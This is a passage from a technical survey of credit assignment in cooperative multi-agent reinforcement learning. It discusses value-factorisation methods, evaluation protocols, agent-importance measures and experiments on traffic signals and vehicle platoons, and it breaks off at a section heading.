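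Like hysteretic Q-learning, this gives less weight to disappointing results. The targets come from a second, unrestricted network.

In the two-light example, weighting the best joint action more heavily breaks the tie. Fit 1 has an error of 8α, while the best version of fit 2 has an error of 16α/(1 + α), which is larger for any α below 1. Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that a suitable α always recovers the best joint action, but a small change to the example contradicts it. If U's lone release cost the team 20 points instead of 14, fit 1's error would be 50α, so fit 2 would have the smaller error for every α and U would again choose to hold.

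Their standard example of QMIX failing also needs a correction. In this three-action game, the team gets 8 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The fit they present gives −12 for the best joint action and matches the payoffs elsewhere, for a squared error of 400. A fit with 8 for the best joint action and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic, has an error of 288, and selects the right action. If the top payoff were 6 instead of 8, the best monotonic fit would select the wrong action.

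**QPLEX** can represent every joint value that satisfies the IGM condition. In a slightly simplified form, it computes

Q_tot = V(s) + Σ λᵢ(s, a) · [Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·)].

Each bracket is zero for the agent's highest-valued action and negative for any other. The weights λᵢ are positive but can depend on the whole joint action, so QPLEX can lower the team's value by as much as necessary when agents depart from their highest-valued actions. Suppose V is −2 and each light's value for holding is 1 point below its value for releasing. QPLEX can then fit the team's values exactly: a weight of 4 on U's holding gives −6 when D releases, a weight of 12 on D's holding gives −14 when U releases, and weights of 4 on each give −10 when both hold.

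An exact fit can be hard to learn. Rashid and colleagues tested the methods on a game in which eight predators hunt prey and the team loses 2 points if only one predator attempts a capture. QMIX failed, and so did QPLEX, even though it can represent the solution. QTRAN succeeded, and both versions of weighted QMIX succeeded faster. But on corridor, a difficult StarCraft map, weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the design of its second network.

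### Whether a per-agent value is credit

It is tempting to read Qᵢ as agent i's share of the team's result. For a sum, Wang and colleagues worked out exactly what the values converge to in each round of fitting. If every agent observes the full state, the answer is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | s, aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y | s] + wᵢ(s).

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others behave as they did in the data. The second term is most of the overall average target. The numbers wᵢ can take any values that sum to zero across the agents.

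Because of wᵢ, the absolute level of an agent's value is meaningless. For example, adding 100 to both of U's values and subtracting 100 from both of D's leaves every total unchanged. Only the difference between the values of an agent's own actions is informative, and that difference depends on the data. For U, the difference between releasing and holding is the same one it would estimate by learning alone, so it changes sign as D learns to release. The additive fit estimates this difference with less noise because D's value accounts for D's average effect. When U releases, D's choice changes the reward by 12 points, but after an additive fit to uniform data, the error is only 2 points whichever action D takes.

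Wang and colleagues describe this as implicit counterfactual credit assignment and compare it with COMA, which it only partly resembles. COMA's credit for U depends on what D did in that round, whereas the additive value averages over D's behaviour and gives U a gap of 0 when D releases half the time. The formula assumes that the agents chose their actions independently and that every joint action can occur. A replay memory that mixes rounds from several stages of training can violate the independence assumption, because both lights may have held often early on and released often later.

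The data also affect whether training converges. Wang and colleagues built a two-agent, two-state game in which additive values grow without limit if the data are uniformly random and the discount factor is above 0.8. The values stayed stable when the agents collected new data with their current policies and explored only 1% or 10% of the time. A method that can represent every IGM function converges to the optimal values even with fixed data, if the data cover every joint action. In tests with fixed data on nine StarCraft maps, QPLEX and QTRAN did well and VDN did poorly.

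More flexible methods make the per-agent values even less informative. In the QTRAN example, U's penalty for holding could be any positive number up to 4. In the QPLEX example, it could be 1 or 1,000, because a smaller weight would offset the larger penalty. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls these numbers utilities and treats them only as a ranking of each agent's actions. The Shapley-based SHAQ is an attempt to give such values a more definite meaning.

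*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) offers a weaker interpretation, in which VDN credits an agent according to how well its state and action predict the team's return. An agent's state and action can predict the return without contributing to it. If U observes heavy traffic, for example, its values can fall because the whole district is about to have delays that U did nothing to cause. For the same reason, Zhang argues that predictive value and causal contribution should not both be called "credit".

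### StarCraft results and the effect of tuning

QMIX became popular because of its results in StarCraft II battles. Rashid and colleagues compared it with VDN and with independent learners on six maps, using 20 training runs per method. The independent learners never won consistently. VDN did better and matched QMIX on a map with eight identical marines per side. QMIX had its largest lead on two maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

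On the two mixed maps shown, QMIX needed both the state and a nonlinear mixing function to get its full lead over VDN. A version whose mixing weights ignored the state did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

Several later methods reported higher scores than QMIX. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) found that many of these gains came from programming details. Hu and colleagues tuned ordinary QMIX by changing the optimiser, the size of the replay memory, the width of the networks, the length of the exploration period and how targets combine several steps of reward. On the corridor map, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100%. On another map where it had never won, its win rate reached 93%, with 38 percentage points added by lengthening the exploration period alone.

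They then tuned every method with the same procedure. The averages below cover nine StarCraft maps and one predator–prey task. The last column shows the map where these four methods' results differ most, in which three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots.

| Method | Average score (%) | Wins on the map with the widest spread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9 | 75 |
| QPLEX | 92.5 | 68 |
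| VDN | 91.2 | 43 |
| Weighted QMIX | 90.5 | 56 |

Without that map, VDN averages 96.5 and QMIX 97.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the monotonic restriction helps agents learn from fewer samples in these tasks. The results also suggest that most of the maps seldom require the kind of simultaneous coordination that QMIX cannot represent, so they are a poor test of methods designed to represent it.

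Newer benchmarks vary more from one battle to the next. Baisero and colleagues used nine scenarios from SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft tests with random unit types, and trained each method five times per scenario. VDN was not competitive. QPLEX did very well in some scenarios but became unstable in two. Their own method, QFIX, replaces QPLEX's several sets of weights with a single positive weight that depends on the joint action:

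Q_tot = b(s) + w(s, a) · Σ [Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·)].

A variant that adds this correction to VDN's sum performed at least as well as QPLEX overall and was more stable. For battles of 20 against 20, its combining network had about 138,000 parameters, compared with 882,000 for QPLEX. In three Overcooked layouts, however, a more complex variant built on QMIX did best.

Value factorisation remained a standard tool in 2026. *SACHI* (2026) builds on QMIX and adds communication between the agents' networks. *QSIM* (2026) corrects a tendency to overestimate values, and VDN, QMIX and QPLEX each performed as well or better with it in every environment tested. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all three as baselines, in the tuned software Hu and colleagues released. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning*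 (2026) concludes that no single way of combining values solves every task.

Baisero and colleagues call it an open question whether a team's value should be split at all, and multi-agent PPO performs strongly without explicit credit assignment. Le and Ta argue that when local rewards are available, it is inherently inefficient to add them up and then train a network to separate them again. Their objection applies directly to traffic lights, which can usually measure their own queues.

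### QLLM, a combining function written by a language model

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, replace the trained mixing network with a short program written by a language model. The program computes

Q_tot = Σ wᵢ(s) · Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + b(s),

where the formulas for the weights wᵢ and the offset b stay fixed during training. One language model receives a description of the task and the state variables and writes three candidate functions. The system runs each one and returns any error messages for correction. A second model picks the best candidate, which guides the next round of writing. After three rounds, ordinary training begins. The models never see how well the agents perform with a candidate.

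Using the language model DeepSeek-R1, QLLM did better than seven other methods, including QMIX, QPLEX and COMA, in foraging, simulated football and two StarCraft maps. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it kept working with 15 and 25 agents, while the other methods got much worse. QLLM had 14% to 37% fewer trainable parameters than the average of four methods with mixing networks. It took 5.4 hours to train for two million StarCraft steps, plus about 15 minutes for each round of writing the function, while QMIX took 9.1 hours to train.

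The StarCraft result is mainly about learning speed. Li and colleagues used the older software without the tuning from Hu and colleagues, who report that even untuned QMIX can win 96% and 100% of battles on the same two maps. The prompt also contained tactical advice, such as giving more weight to units that attack while keeping their distance and no weight to dead units, so some of the advantage may come from human knowledge that the other methods did not receive. Without the second model's selection, writing one function improved only slightly on QMIX on these maps.

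In any single state, QLLM's formula is a weighted sum, so it has the same limitation as VDN. Li and colleagues justify the formula with an approximation near the best joint action that treats actions as continuous, but all their tests used discrete actions. Their description also allows the weights to take any value, and a negative weight would break the IGM condition because the action an agent valued most would then lower the total.

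Li and colleagues present readable code as another advantage, and their football example shows both its benefit and its limits. The function is supposed to give the most weight to a player carrying the ball near the opponent's goal. According to the prompt, the second of three possession variables means that the agents' team has the ball, but the function checks the first, which means that nobody has it. Whenever the team has the ball, the function therefore applies its rule for defending, which favours players close to the ball. It also identifies the ball carrier from variables that the prompt describes as invalid.

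Nobody could find such an error by reading the weights of a mixing network. But the second language model did not catch this one, and Li and colleagues still report that QLLM beat the other methods in football. The agents' networks can partly compensate for bad weights, since halving an agent's weight doesn't change the total if the agent's values double. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the function divides credit as its code appears to.

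## Testing whether a credit method caused the improvement

A team trained with a new credit method may score higher for reasons unrelated to credit, such as a better learning rate, a larger critic or a few lucky runs. Even if the credit signal caused the gain, the credit it assigns may not match each agent's contribution. SHAQ trained strong StarCraft teams although its theory gives all agents equal credit when they act optimally. Accurate credit may also improve performance only modestly. COSAC's credit was far more accurate than a shared score, but with ten agents it reduced the team's shortfall by only 18%. Team performance and credit accuracy therefore need separate tests.

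### Changing only the credit signal

To test the first claim, an experimenter can do the following:

1. Use the same networks, inputs, environment reward and amount of training in every version, and change only the score each agent learns from.
2. Spend the same effort on tuning each version.
3. Choose the tasks in advance, train each version at least ten times, and report an interval for the difference.
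4. Include one version that gives every agent the same team score and another that shuffles the credits between agents.
5. Compare the trained teams with the best conventional controller.

In the COMA experiments, most of COMA's lead over single-agent critics came from the central critic rather than the counterfactual baseline, which shows why the compared versions need the same networks and inputs. Any simulator runs that a method uses to calculate credit should count as part of its training, since the other versions could have learned from those runs.

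Tuning each version equally requires a separate search for each, over the same number of settings. If one method's scores are twice as large as another's, the same learning rate can produce larger policy changes. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) varied 15 settings, one at a time, for MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks covering robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and voltage control. In nine of the tasks, the settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

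Using the best settings for each task raised performance by an average of 52.60% under normal conditions, 34.78% during disturbances, and 60.34% after them. Picking the best of many settings exaggerates such gains, which also depend on the range tried. Here, the learning rates differed by a factor of 100. But the chosen settings also helped a separate method designed for robustness, so the gains were not just luck. A 20% gain over an untuned baseline is therefore very weak evidence that a credit method caused the improvement.

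The study tested about 3,060 trained teams in 27 conditions each, for a total of 82,620 experiments. Teams that performed well in normal conditions also tended to perform well under mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Teams that coped with noise in all agents' actions could still fail when one agent's observations were noisy. An improvement in an undisturbed simulator is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in a system with a broken sensor.

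*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 papers, a third of which reported no proper measure of uncertainty, and proposes a test protocol with a default of ten training runs. If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods extends about 15 points either side of the estimate with five runs per method, and about 9 with ten. Testing one trained team in thousands of episodes measures that team precisely but doesn't show what another training run would produce.

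The protocol also re-tests the best saved policy in 320 episodes, ten times the usual number. The highest score from 200 short tests is probably inflated by chance, and testing the policy on new episodes removes that bias.

Choosing tasks after the results are known can change the outcome of a comparison. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data from 14 StarCraft maps, on which QMIX outperformed VDN. When they kept only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN needed fewer samples to learn.

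Shuffling the credits tests whether it matters which agent gets which score. At each step, the training program computes the credits as usual and then assigns them to the agents at random, so their sizes and timing stay the same. If the shuffled version learns just as well, the improvement came from something else, such as more frequent feedback. MARS-RA's large lead over MAPPO, for example, still needs this control.

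The shuffled version may still learn something, especially in a small team. When both lights choose at random, COMA gives D an average of +4 for releasing and −4 for holding. If the program swaps the two lights' credits half the time, these averages become +2 and −2, so D still learns to release. If credits were shuffled among a hundred agents, each would get its own only 1% of the time. So the size of the drop in performance is more informative than whether the shuffled team learns at all.

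Comparing the agents with a conventional controller shows whether learning was worthwhile. In one of COMA's StarCraft battles, a hand-written rule beat every learning method. In networked control, the equivalent would be a well-tuned traffic-signal plan or an established voltage controller, given the same measurements as the agents.

### PPO without explicit credit

IPPO and MAPPO are important baselines because they train each agent with PPO on the whole team reward, without trying to divide it among the agents. Only MAPPO uses a centralised critic.

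*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) found that IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) describes those IPPO results as worse than QMIX's overall. It reports a new comparison on 23 maps, with equally large hyperparameter searches for each method. The table shows median win rates over six training runs on five of the hardest maps.

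| Map | MAPPO (%) | IPPO (%) | QMIX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Mixed units with medical support | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Some of these gaps are unreliable. IPPO's standard deviation on the hydralisk map was 33 points, and QMIX won every battle on corridor after Hu and colleagues tuned it. MAPPO's results vary just as much. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list a 0% win rate for it on corridor, taken from other researchers' work at the time, but Yu and colleagues later got 100%.

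PPO's limit on policy changes seems to be one reason for its success. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limits on both policy and critic updates, IPPO did badly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore its performance. They suggest the policy limit protects agents from some of the instability caused by their teammates' learning, but they did not measure that instability directly.

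These results show that a team can do well on many common benchmarks without explicit credit assignment, but they leave open whether better credit assignment would help, because PPO and QMIX differ in much more than how they handle credit. The benchmarks may also pose coordination problems that are too easy to reveal a benefit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO can fail in games where an agent is punished for trying to cooperate unless its partner does the same. They conclude that the StarCraft maps on which IPPO did well don't have this problem, perhaps because agents can coordinate in a series of easier steps.

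Another weakness is that some maps barely require agents to react to what they observe. *SMACv2* (2022) tested this by letting agents observe only the current time step and their own identity. These agents still won a meaningful share of battles on many of the older maps by learning what to do at each time step regardless of what was happening.

The difference between two methods can also depend on team size. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, IPPO averaged 24.00 with two players and MAPPO averaged 23.89. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. Both methods use the same undivided reward, so MAPPO's advantage with five players comes from the information its critic receives. Results from teams of five, or even 27, are a poor guide to controlling traffic lights in a city with hundreds of junctions, where most of the noise in a team reward comes from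 agents that a given light cannot affect.

No method wins consistently on other tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, eight agents foraging on a large grid scored 0.41 with MAPPO, 0.02 with QMIX and 0.01 with QPLEX. In a game where two paddles keep a ball in play, QMIX scored about 200 and MAPPO 13. The benchmark mostly used default or previously published settings, so tuning could change either result. A new credit method should therefore have to beat tuned versions of both PPO and value factorisation on the same task.

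### Removing agents from a trained team

Checking whether credit scores are accurate requires a measure of contribution that doesn't come from the method itself. COMA's credits average zero for every agent because its baseline is the average over that agent's own actions, and the level of a VDN value is arbitrary. So for these methods, the useful test is whether the difference in score between two of an agent's actions matches the difference in outcome when the simulation is rerun with each action.

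To measure an agent's overall contribution, the tester can replace that agent in a trained team for whole episodes and record how much the team's return falls. The replacement could do nothing, act at random, copy a teammate's action or use a policy saved early in training. If a method ranks an agent's contribution highly but the return doesn't fall with any of these replacements, the ranking is suspect.

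Replacing one agent at a time can understate the importance of agents that can substitute for each other. If two junctions each provide an alternative route, replacing either has no effect, but replacing both blocks the district. Replacing junctions in pairs will reveal this. An agent may also look more essential than it is because teammates trained with it perform poorly without it. Retraining the remaining agents shows how much of the loss they can make up.

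Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, developed a cheaper measure called agent importance:

Iᵢ = (1/T) Σ [rₜ − rₜ⁻ⁱ].

Here rₜ is the team reward at step t, rₜ⁻ⁱ is what that reward would have been if agent i had done nothing at that step, and T is the number of steps. The program makes one copy of the simulator for each agent, runs a single step in each copy with that agent inactive, and then continues the real episode. The tester can track the resulting average difference reward in test episodes throughout training, but the agents do not learn from it.

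With 20 agents, this takes 20 extra simulator steps for each real one. Exact Shapley values require evaluating about a million groups of agents, and Mahjoub and colleagues took roughly two hours to calculate them for one step.

In foraging and warehouse tasks with four agents, agent importance correlated at about 0.98 to 1.00 with both the Shapley values and the agents' individual rewards, which the agents never saw. Shapley values matched the ranking by individual reward somewhat more often than agent importance did. In another foraging test, Mahjoub and colleagues fixed the agents' levels at 1, 2 and 3, and agent importance ranked them in the expected order.

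This close agreement is partly due to the tasks. A warehouse robot earns the reward for a delivery by itself, so all three measures should be nearly the same. They can differ sharply when the agents' actions interact. If both traffic lights release 90% of the time and an inactive light holds, U's importance is +2.88, meaning the trained team would lose 2.88 points a round without U, but U's average Shapley value is −0.36.

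Mahjoub and colleagues used the measure to investigate why MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method, outperformed MAPPO in foraging. MAA2C's agents had more equal importance by the end of training. This makes sense because the task assigns levels at random in each episode, so no agent should always contribute the most. Similarly, when agents did not share a network, a few of them dominated and the team did worse. Both analyses used one training run, so they suggest explanations but don't establish them. Li, Mao and colleagues, however, found that sharing a network often reduced performance, and they argue that junctions and grid nodes need different strategies.

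Agent importance also compares rewards only at the step where the agent is inactive, so, like the method of Castellini and colleagues, it misses any benefit that comes later. In a StarCraft battle with mixed units, the best strategy requires some marines to die early so that others survive. Mahjoub and colleagues treat the low importance of the marines that die as correct, since they can't contribute afterwards. But if their deaths help the team win, agent importance misses that contribution. Replacing an agent for the whole episode would include it, but would require one extra episode per agent.

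Doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when an idle robot blocks an aisle, and some simulators don't offer a do-nothing action. Mahjoub and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which inactivity gave better estimates of Shapley values than random actions or copying a teammate.

### Inferring contributions without a reward

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) proposed Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs) in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for cases where the tester has the trained policies but no reward to compare. ICVs are based on the idea that an agent often helps its teammates by making it clearer what they should do.

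The method works as follows:

1. Record the state before and after all agents act.
2. Put the agents in a random order and update their parts of the state one at a time.
3. After updating agent i's part, recalculate the action probabilities of the agents later in the order.
4. Credit agent i with the total increase in their certainty, and average this credit over orders and time steps.

Agent j's certainty is log|Aⱼ| − H(Aⱼ | s), where |Aⱼ| is the number of actions available to it and H is the entropy of its policy. Suppose D is undecided until it observes that U has released, and then releases with 90% probability. D's certainty rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, and U gets that as credit. But U would get the same credit if D became 90% likely to hold, even though the expected team reward would then be −12.8 instead of −3.2. A second version of the measure therefore checks whether agents would make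 similar choices in each other's positions, but agents can also agree on a wrong choice.

In a foraging task where three agents had to load the same item together, actions that made teammates more certain about what to do also tended to raise the critic's estimate of their future rewards. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain as predators approached, but the critic's estimate of its future rewards fell. In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more certain just before one goal, but on average no group of players noticeably affected that player's certainty or expected reward.

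Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that certainty can indicate either a helpful or a harmful contribution, so interpreting it requires knowing the task. They also compared ICVs with the critic's estimates rather than with reruns in which an agent was removed, so the agreement in foraging is weaker evidence than agreement with such reruns would be.

The method assumes trained policies that choose actions at random, and agents that observe the full state. It can run with partial observations, but it will miss effects that teammates can't see. It also assumes that an agent's action changes only its own part of the state, which is a serious problem for traffic. When U releases cars, D's queue grows. Because that queue belongs to D's part of the state, the method would update it only on D's turn, and U would get neither credit nor blame for the change.

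### When the team's score hides what the agents are doing

Two teams with the same return may work in very different ways. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tested this in a simulator where agents choose tasks at different locations. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between two algorithms, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one team's agents lost turns at least twice as often as the other's.

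Penalising these conflicts during training reduced them by 22.4% for one algorithm and 11.7% for QMIX, but changed the task return by less than 0.4%. A credit method could likewise improve coordination without changing the score, or raise the score while the agents coordinate as badly as before. A low conflict count does not by itself show that agents are working well together. In a warehouse test with four robots, those trained with MAPPO rarely got in each other's way but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Robots trained with IPPO blocked each other 14 times as often and made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

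Agents can keep changing even when their score is steady. *Using Graph Analysis to Study Networks of Adaptive Agent* (Abdallah, AAMAS 2010) describes a network of cooperative learners whose global performance improved and then levelled off, which researchers usually take as a sign of stability. But the agents were still changing how they interacted, and performance later dropped significantly.

Abdallah exposed the problem with a graph measure that summarises how each agent interacts with its neighbours, including how unevenly it divides its interactions among them. Counting neighbours would not be enough, because a traffic light that starts sending nearly all its cars down one of four roads still has four neighbours, even though the traffic network now works very differently. Plotting such a measure next to the team's reward, and training well after the reward levels off, makes this kind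 of instability much easier to catch.

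## What has been measured in traffic signals and vehicle platoons

Traffic signals are convenient for testing credit methods because each light can measure its own queue, which lets a designer choose how much the queues at the other lights count toward its reward. The experiments described here all used simulators, mostly with 5 × 5 grids or maps of real districts.

### Weighting rewards by distance

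The spatial discount factor, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly another agent's reward loses weight with distance. Agent i learns from

r̃ᵢ = Σ α^d(i, j) · rⱼ,

where the sum runs over all agents j, and d(i, j) is the number of links between i and j. At α = 0, a light learns only from its own reward, and at α = 1 it learns from the whole network's. At α = 0.9, a light five links away still counts for 59%.

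In the two-light example, U learns from its own reward plus α times D's. When D releases 20% of the time, a release by U raises U's reward by 4.2 points and lowers D's by 6.6, so it changes the reward U learns from by 4.2 − 6.6α. If α is below about 0.64, U learns to release, which is the wrong action. At α = 0.9 the change is −1.7, which has the right sign but is smaller in magnitude than the team's true change of −2.4. Discounting D's reward also makes U switch too early. At α = 0.9, U prefers releasing once D releases 44% of the time, but the team benefits only when D releases more than 50% of the time.

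In return, the reward becomes less noisy. If all junctions have equally large, independent noise, setting α = 0.9 cuts the noise for the central light of a 5 × 5 grid by 21%. The reduction is much larger in a big city, because even on an unlimited grid the noise would not exceed that of about 91 equally weighted junctions.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the factor to traffic control in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, using a method called MA2C. They set α to 0.75 and gave each light its neighbours' latest action probabilities, called policy fingerprints. Each light chose which movements got a green signal every five seconds. The grid had 25 lights with five options each, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ joint actions.

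On the grid, MA2C scored −414 on average, compared with −845 for independent learners trained on the whole network's reward. A greedy rule that gives the green light to the largest number of approaching vehicles scored −972. On a map of Monaco with 30 signalised intersections, MA2C was the only learning method that beat the greedy rule. Its average trip delay was 114 seconds, compared with 144 for the rule and 165 for the independent learners.

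MA2C differed from the independent learners in the reward weights and the fingerprints, and also scaled down the neighbours' traffic readings by α. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the reward weights contributed.

### Reward weights, fingerprints and messages

A 2020 study by Chu and colleagues went further towards separating these effects. It used the same kind of grid, 28 Monaco intersections and two tasks with platoons of eight vehicles. The six methods shared one basic learning algorithm and had hidden layers of the same size, but differed in what the agents told each other:

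- Independent learners exchanged nothing.
- ConseNet averaged the critics of neighbouring agents during training.
- The fingerprint method passed on the neighbours' latest action probabilities.
- CommNet, DIAL and NeurComm also sent learned messages while the agents were operating.

In NeurComm, the study's own method, each light receives its neighbours' traffic readings, latest action probabilities and memory vectors at every step. The memory vectors are learned summaries of what the neighbours have observed so far. The light encodes the three inputs separately, joins them and uses the result to update its own memory, from which it chooses an action. CommNet averages the neighbours' memories and DIAL sums its encoded inputs, so both lose some detail.

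Each light's memory includes information from its neighbours' earlier memories, so information spreads one link at a time. Information about a queue reaches a light five links away 20 seconds late. Training also uses the receiving lights' errors to adjust the sender's neural network, so each light learns to send messages that help the others.

Chu and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.6 and 1 for each method. The table shows average scores over 50 test episodes, with the best α in brackets.

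| Method | Grid | Monaco | Platoon catching up | Platoon slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −160.2 (0.9) | −369.7 (0.9) | −261.7 (1) | −2,209 (0.8) |
| ConseNet | −187.5 (0.9) | −528.9 (0.9) | −419.7 (1) | −1,038 (0.8) |
| Fingerprints | −155.9 (0.95) | −359.4 (0.9) | −57.8 (1) | −697.9 (0.9) |
| DIAL | −214.4 (1) | −339.4 (0.9) | −246.4 (1) | −1,112 (1) |
| CommNet | −165.1 (1) | −263.0 (0.9) | −95.6 (1) | −950.8 (1) |
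| NeurComm | −136.1 (1) | −226.3 (1) | −94.6 (1) | −934.7 (1) |

A separate test changed only α, which sets the reward weights. With a suitable α, independent learners learned much better and more steadily in every task except catching up, where α hardly mattered. This is good evidence that the weights help, although the study shows the effect only as learning curves. Methods with learned messages usually did best at α = 1. The study's explanation is that a traffic light with only local information cannot predict distant rewards, and messages give it some of the missing information. This explanation fits the results better than noise reduction alone, because α = 0.9 removes little noise on so small a grid.

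In traffic signal control, adding fingerprints to independent learners improved the score by only about 3% on each map, and part of that difference could come from the separately tuned values of α. Fingerprints made a much larger difference in vehicle platoons.

NeurComm, in which agents exchange messages, scored 15% better than the independent learners on the grid and 39% better in Monaco. But NeurComm also receives the neighbours' traffic readings directly, and the independent learners do not, so the gain combines better communication with more information. The extra information is not enough by itself, since DIAL receives the same readings and did worse than the independent learners on the grid. In a further test with α fixed at 1, keeping the inputs separate and adding fingerprints each helped in some tasks, and their gains added together.

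All six methods used a critic that takes the neighbours' actions as input. Such a critic estimates an agent's average value with its neighbours' actions held fixed, much like COMA's baseline. The table therefore provides no evidence on whether a counterfactual baseline helps.

### Lights that blocked the entry roads

In Monaco, the best queue scores went with some of the longest trip delays.

| Method | Average queue (vehicles) | Average speed (m/s) | Trip delay (s) |
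|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | 1.27 | 0.55 | 569 |
| CommNet | 1.56 | 0.61 | 847 |
| Fingerprints | 1.87 | 1.26 | 428 |
| DIAL | 1.88 | 0.94 | 506 |
| Independent | 1.93 | 2.36 | 295 |
| ConseNet | 2.74 | 1.03 | 540 |

Chu and colleagues found that the communicating policies blocked short roads at the edge of the network. This kept cars out of the district but left a small queue on each entry road.

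In the example of the two lights, suppose U loses one point for each queued car and its entry road has room for six. U then loses six points by holding traffic, whether four or four hundred more cars are waiting outside the map. A credit method that measured U's contribution perfectly would still reward it for holding them there.

The 2019 study left waiting time out of the Monaco reward to make values easier to learn, and noted that the lights would not learn to reduce delay directly as a result. The 2020 study used only queues in the reward on both maps. On the grid, the mismatch was reversed. Independent learners had a reasonable queue score but an average trip delay of 2,067 seconds, compared with 293 seconds for NeurComm. Counting the cars waiting to enter and reporting trip delay alongside the reward would reveal both problems.

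### Platoons of eight vehicles

In the platoon tasks, each of eight vehicles tries to keep a 20-metre gap to the vehicle in front while matching a target speed. Every 0.1 seconds, each agent chooses how strongly a standard car-following rule should react to the gap and to the difference in speed, and the rule then sets the acceleration. In the catching-up task, one gap starts three to four times too long. In the slowing-down task, all the vehicles start too fast and have to reach 15 metres per second within half a minute.

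Fingerprints alone scored best in both tasks, ahead of NeurComm, which includes fingerprints as well as other messages. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in simple tasks that require fast reactions.

Collisions explain much of the difference between the methods when the platoon slows down. The independent learners crashed in all 50 test episodes, NeurComm in 13, and the fingerprint method, which did best, in 8 (16%). Disturbances still travelled down the platoon to the last vehicle. The comparison included only learning methods, so it does not show whether any of them improved on the car-following rule with fixed settings.

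The collision penalty assigns credit badly because every vehicle loses 1,000 points after a crash, whichever one caused it. The spatial discount cannot correct this. If distance is counted in vehicles, α = 0.8 gives a vehicle in the middle of the platoon a total penalty of about 5,300 points and one at either end about 4,200. The middle vehicle is penalised more only because it has more close neighbours.

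### Crediting a light within its neighbourhood

The spatial discount determines which rewards a light learns from, but it does not separate the light's own effect on those rewards from its neighbours' effects. *SocialLight* (Goel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by applying COMA's comparison within each light's neighbourhood, meaning the light and the junctions directly connected to it. The critic receives only the neighbourhood's observations and actions, so its input does not grow with the size of the city.

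COMA's original formula did not work well here. In training, a version that applied it locally failed to improve the team's return. Goel and colleagues suspect that the critic's large early errors misled the policies, and they changed the advantage to

Aᵢ = r + γb′ − b.

Here r is the neighbourhood's actual reward, b is COMA's baseline for light i, and b′ is the same baseline at the next step. The method combines these estimates over several future steps.

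Using the actual reward instead of the critic's estimate matters when the critic is wrong. Suppose both lights release after choosing at random, and an untrained critic rates U's release at −10 and holding at −2, when the true values are −2 and −6. The baseline is the average of the two ratings, −6. COMA gives U a credit of −10 − (−6) = −4, which discourages the right action. Using the actual reward gives −2 − (−6) = +4. If U had held, its credit would have been −6 − (−6) = 0, so the two credits differ by 4, as the true values do. In longer tasks, errors in b′ can still bias the result.

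The most useful experiment compared SocialLight with the same basic learner trained on other rewards, using a 5 × 5 grid.

| What each light learned from | Trip time (s) | Cumulative delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 395.04 | 184.60 |
| The sum of its neighbourhood's rewards | 386.01 | 159.23 |
| SocialLight's credit for the same sum | 309.81 | 106.51 |

Adding the neighbours' rewards shortened the average trip by only 9 seconds. Separating out the light's own contribution to the sum shortened it by another 76 seconds, or 20%, and reduced delay by 33%. The last two versions used policy networks with the same design and inputs, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of credit assignment.

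The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because SocialLight's critic also receives the neighbours' actions. It is also unclear how reliable the gap between the two trip times is, because their standard deviations, 306 and 244 seconds, probably describe differences between vehicles rather than between training runs. Testing a version that shuffled the credits among neighbours would strengthen the evidence.

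### Up to 196 intersections

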